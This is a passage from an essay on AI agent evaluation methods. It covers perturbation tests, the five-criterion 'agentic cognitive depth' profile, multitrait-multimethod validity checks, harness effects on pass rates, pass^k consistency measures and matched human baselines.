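Suppose the shop's suppliers changed two things on the same day. They raised some prices, and they replaced messages such as "cola, $1.20 a can" with a table of prices per crate of 24. A's earnings could have fallen because it didn't adapt to the new prices or because it misread the table. To find out, the evaluator can run the second period in four versions. The table shows what A might earn under each explanation:

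| Second period | If A misreads the table | If A doesn't adapt to prices |
|---|---|---|
| Old prices, old format | 900 | 900 |
| Old prices, new format | 540 | 890 |
| New prices, old format | 860 | 510 |
| New prices, new format | 500 | 500 |

The top and bottom rows are the same under both explanations, so the original test couldn't show which was correct, but the middle rows differ. If A misreads the table, the new format alone lowers its result by 360 and the new prices alone lower it by only 40. If A fails to adapt, the new format lowers it by 10 and the new prices by 390.

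Two more controls would strengthen the result. The evaluator could ask A for the price of one can after each message, which tests reading directly. The evaluator could also use a program that knows the new prices to calculate the most an agent could still earn. If that maximum fell from 1,000 to 600, an agent whose earnings fell from 900 to 510 would have dropped only from 90% to 85% of the maximum, so most of its loss would come from a harder market.

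### Agentic cognitive depth

Upreti and colleagues propose using controlled changes like these, called perturbations, to test a whole profile of abilities they call "agentic cognitive depth". The profile builds on a common description of an agent as a language model with planning, memory, tools and control flow, which determines what happens next and when to stop. Four of the five criteria each measure how well the agent uses one of these components. The fifth measures whether the agent monitors the whole run and steps in when something is going wrong. Current agents usually have no separate component for this.

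| Criterion | Component | Evidence in a run | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context sensitivity | Control flow | Grasps what a request implies; takes more steps on harder tasks | Edit details that matter and details that don't |
| Temporal continuity | Memory | Recalls earlier facts, keeps commitments, notices contradictions | Add conflicting facts; lengthen the gap before a fact is needed; extend the session beyond what the model can hold |
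| Multimodal coordination | Tools | Combines text, images and tool results; notices when they disagree | Remove tools or types of input and compare the full set with the best single one |
| Adaptive interaction | Planning | Improves during the session; changes strategy after a failure | Put different kinds of error into tool results |
| Metacognitive monitoring | Usually missing | Predicts its own success; spends more effort on harder tasks; notices failures | Vary the difficulty, include impossible tasks and ask for predictions |

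For agent *s* on task *u*, the profile is

D(s, u) = (C, T, M, A, Mc)

with the criteria in the same order as in the table and each score between 0 and 1. An agent's overall profile is its average over many tasks. Upreti and colleagues suggest ways to calculate the scores but leave the final rules to whoever builds the benchmark. Context sensitivity, for instance, could combine how often behavior stays the same after an irrelevant edit with how often it changes after a relevant one.

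Evaluators can apply perturbations to tasks from existing benchmarks. Upreti and colleagues expect a profile to cost only a few times as much as an ordinary evaluation, because each task needs one extra run per perturbation. That estimate is probably too low, because Liu and Han found that outcomes can change even when the setup stays the same. A changed run and an unchanged run can therefore differ by chance, so the evaluator needs several of each. Upreti and colleagues would also observe agents in real use and, where possible, examine the model's internal activity.

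The profile measures planning through adaptive interaction, so it has no separate score for making a plan. An agent that makes an excellent plan and never meets an error would provide little evidence for this measure. The suggested adaptation score, which measures how often an agent tries a different approach after a failure, could also reward the wrong behavior. If a connection drops for a second, the best response is to try the same thing again, and an agent that switched at random after every failure would look adaptive. Upreti and colleagues also propose checking whether the response suits the type of error, which would address much of this problem.

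They also treat a high benchmark score combined with a low score on one criterion as evidence that the benchmark overstates the agent's ability. This is sometimes true, but the benchmark may not have required the ability that criterion measures. A program that summarizes one document, for example, hardly needs long-term memory. The criteria also overlap, so one mistake can lower several scores.

Upreti and colleagues haven't yet tested their main hypothesis, that the profiles of equally successful agents will differ and predict different failures. The profiles in their paper are illustrative estimates for typical agents, not measurements. As a next step, they suggest applying the five kinds of perturbation to leading agents on unpublished samples from three existing benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3.

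Noise alone makes any two profiles differ, so it is harder and more important to show that the profiles predict when agents will fail. Suppose two agents each complete 60% of their tasks, but one scores 0.4 for temporal continuity and 0.8 for adaptive interaction, while the other has those scores reversed. On new tasks, the first agent, which has the weaker memory, should fail more often in long sessions, and the second should fail more often when a tool breaks. If both agents failed equally often in both situations, the profiles would add nothing useful to the 60% completion rate.

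### Two abilities in two settings

An agent's score on an adaptation test may change with the right perturbation and still have little to do with how the agent adapts elsewhere. Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed a way for psychologists to check for this problem in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. The researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and arranges all the correlations in a table. Tests of the same trait should agree even when they use different methods, and tests of different traits shouldn't agree just because they share a method.

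For agents, the traits could be planning and adaptation, and the methods a game and an office task. In a simple model, each score is

score = λ · ability + μ · setting + error

where "ability" is planning or adaptation, "setting" is general skill at the game or at office work, and λ and μ are how strongly the score depends on each. The invented correlations below assume that planning and adaptation correlate at 0.3 and that skill at the game is unrelated to skill at office work.

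| Scores compared | Two abilities (λ = 0.8, μ = 0.5) | Mostly a game or office effect (λ = 0.3, μ = 0.85) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning in the game and planning in the office | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Adaptation in the game and adaptation in the office | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Planning and adaptation, both in the game | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Planning and adaptation, both in the office | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Planning in one setting and adaptation in the other | 0.19 | 0.03 |
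| The same test, run twice | 0.89 | 0.81 |

The correlations in the middle column support treating planning and adaptation as two abilities. An agent that plans well in the game tends to plan well in the office (0.64), and this correlation is higher than that between planning and adaptation within the game (0.44). In the right-hand column, the game's planning and adaptation scores both mostly measure skill at the game. An evaluator who used only the game would see two repeatable scores with different names and could not tell that they mostly measure the same thing. If every correlation between different tests were about 0.7, the table would suggest one general ability, which is close to what Ilić and Gignac found with exam-style tests.

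Campbell and Fiske found that tests of people often failed this check. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78. But each rating correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait. The ratings probably reflected a general impression of each child more than four separate traits.

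*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied similar reasoning to 56 benchmarks and 53 language models. Model rankings on reasoning benchmarks often matched those on knowledge benchmarks as closely as they matched each other. In one analysis, a shared scoring format, such as multiple choice or grading by another model, predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

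Their method also identified tests with doubtful labels. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Models' accuracy on BBQ followed their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than those on other bias benchmarks, perhaps because a model can answer "John" through either bias or poor reasoning.

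Using this method, Desai and colleagues did find that tests of whether models refuse harmful requests were clearly distinct from tests of whether they refuse harmless ones, as the tests' designers intended. The study used only single-turn tests and didn't remove the effect of general ability, so its results don't show whether planning and adaptation are separate abilities in agents. But they do show why two games wouldn't be enough if both used the same scoring format.

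This check requires many agents. With 20 agents, a correlation of 0.64 has a standard error of about 0.14, which is too large to distinguish it reliably from 0.44. With 100, the standard error is about 0.06. Versions of the same model add less evidence than unrelated models, because they tend to succeed and fail together. The need for so many agents may be one reason the check is rare. Only about 35% of the papers in Bean and colleagues' review compared their benchmark with others of similar abilities, let alone with tests of different ones.

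### Changing the harness

An agent's score depends on its harness as well as its model, so the evaluator should keep the harness fixed while comparing models or applying perturbations. The evaluator should then repeat the experiment in other harnesses to see whether the result holds.

Koc and colleagues ran 19 models in five harnesses, for a total of 84,600 attempts. Among the 18 models that ran in all five, pass rates within one harness typically spanned 47.9 percentage points, while one model's pass rates across the five harnesses typically spanned only 8.3. Among the five highest-scoring models, however, the spans were 7.9 points between models and 9.6 between harnesses. Part of that reversal is automatic, because picking the five best models leaves out the weak ones. The harness still matters to someone choosing among the leading models, as these pass rates from three of the harnesses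 show:

| Model | Pi | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% | 55.4% | 64.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0% | 63.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.6% | 54.1% | 63.7% |

GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by about four points in the Pi harness and trails it by almost eight in Claude Code. Each figure comes from 900 attempts, so this 12-point swing is probably not chance, though a gap of two or three points could be. The harnesses' averages across the 18 models ranged only from 42.2% to 44.7%, so the differences come mostly from how well a harness suits a particular model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, also describes large gaps between harnesses running the same model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks.

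Comparing whole harnesses doesn't show which part made the difference, because the instructions, tools and software all change together, as Koc and colleagues acknowledge. For an adaptation test, the evaluator could leave the tools and instructions the same and change only how much of the conversation the harness keeps. If an agent stopped repeating failed actions once it could see its earlier attempts, the original problem was probably memory.

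### Repeating the runs

Koc and colleagues had each agent attempt every task three times at each of three effort settings. The table compares GPT-6 Astra's results with the results expected if every attempt at every task had a 62.5% chance of passing.

| | One attempt | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% |
| Same chance on every task | 62.5% | 94.7% | 24.4% |

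Astra passed all three attempts on about half the tasks, failed all three on about a quarter and had mixed results on the rest. Its results therefore depended more on the task than on luck. Running the same tasks again would measure Astra's success on them more precisely, but the evaluator needs more tasks to learn how it would do on others.

Some of the mixed results may come from the grading. A language model graded 90 of the 100 tasks, and it agreed with human graders on about 90% of a sample of individual decisions. An evaluator can estimate how much noise the grading adds by grading the same piece of work several times.

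Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, made consistency the main object of a test from Google DeepMind. It has 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four, which differ in details such as names or layout but require the same skill. Each model answers every prompt six times. If *c* of *n* answers are right, the chances that at least one of *k* answers is right, and that all *k* are right, are

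pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. A model that gets five out of six right has a pass@4 of 100%, because any four of its answers include a right one. Its pass^4 is only 5/15, or 33%, because most sets of four include the wrong one.

For a whole family, Kelly and colleagues multiply the four pass^4 values, which gives the chance of getting all 16 answers right. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of single attempts correctly but averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure. If mistakes were spread evenly, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 right only 61% of the time, so the mistakes must be concentrated in certain prompts. About 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models involved visual perception, which is more useful for a developer to know than that models are inconsistent in general.

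These figures probably exaggerate how often models fail on simple questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in a panel had failed. They also tested the models without tools or harnesses, so that the results would reflect the model alone. An agent could be less consistent than the model alone because it has more chances to go wrong, or more consistent because it can check its work.

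The families are also useful for testing planning or adaptation. An evaluator could write four versions of the shop with different products and supplier names but the same price change. An agent that handles the change in only one version may have learned something about that version's products rather than how to adapt.

### Testing people under the same conditions

About 32% of the papers in Bean and colleagues' review compared models with a human baseline. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer the original prompt in each family. The people could use pen and paper but, like the models, had no calculator, web search or other tools. A reviewer then checked whether each wrong answer was a real mistake or the result of an unclear question.

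People scored lower than the test's name might suggest, answering 80.3% of the 315 candidate prompts correctly. Kelly and colleagues then kept only prompts that at least three of the four people had solved and removed others for quality problems, which left 136 with a human accuracy of 90.8%. Much of that rise comes from the selection, since keeping the prompts that most people happened to get right would have raised the average from 80% to about 88% even if every prompt had been equally hard. The best models were more accurate than people, at 96% to 98%, but they also answered the variants, which the people didn't.

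Each person also answered a prompt only once, so there is no human score for getting the same prompt right 16 times out of 16. People might be much more or much less consistent than the models. Comparing reliability would require people to repeat the test, ideally with new variants so they couldn't just remember their answers.

In the shop test, human players would likewise need the same supplier messages and number of decisions as the agent, and the same warning about price changes, if any. People would also remember earlier runs, while an agent can start each run with no memory of the last, so each person should face a different price change every time. Matching conditions doesn't establish measurement invariance, but it removes some simpler explanations for a gap between human and agent scores. If people also lost 40% of their earnings when the messages switched to prices per crate, evaluators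 should fix the messages before drawing conclusions about the agent.
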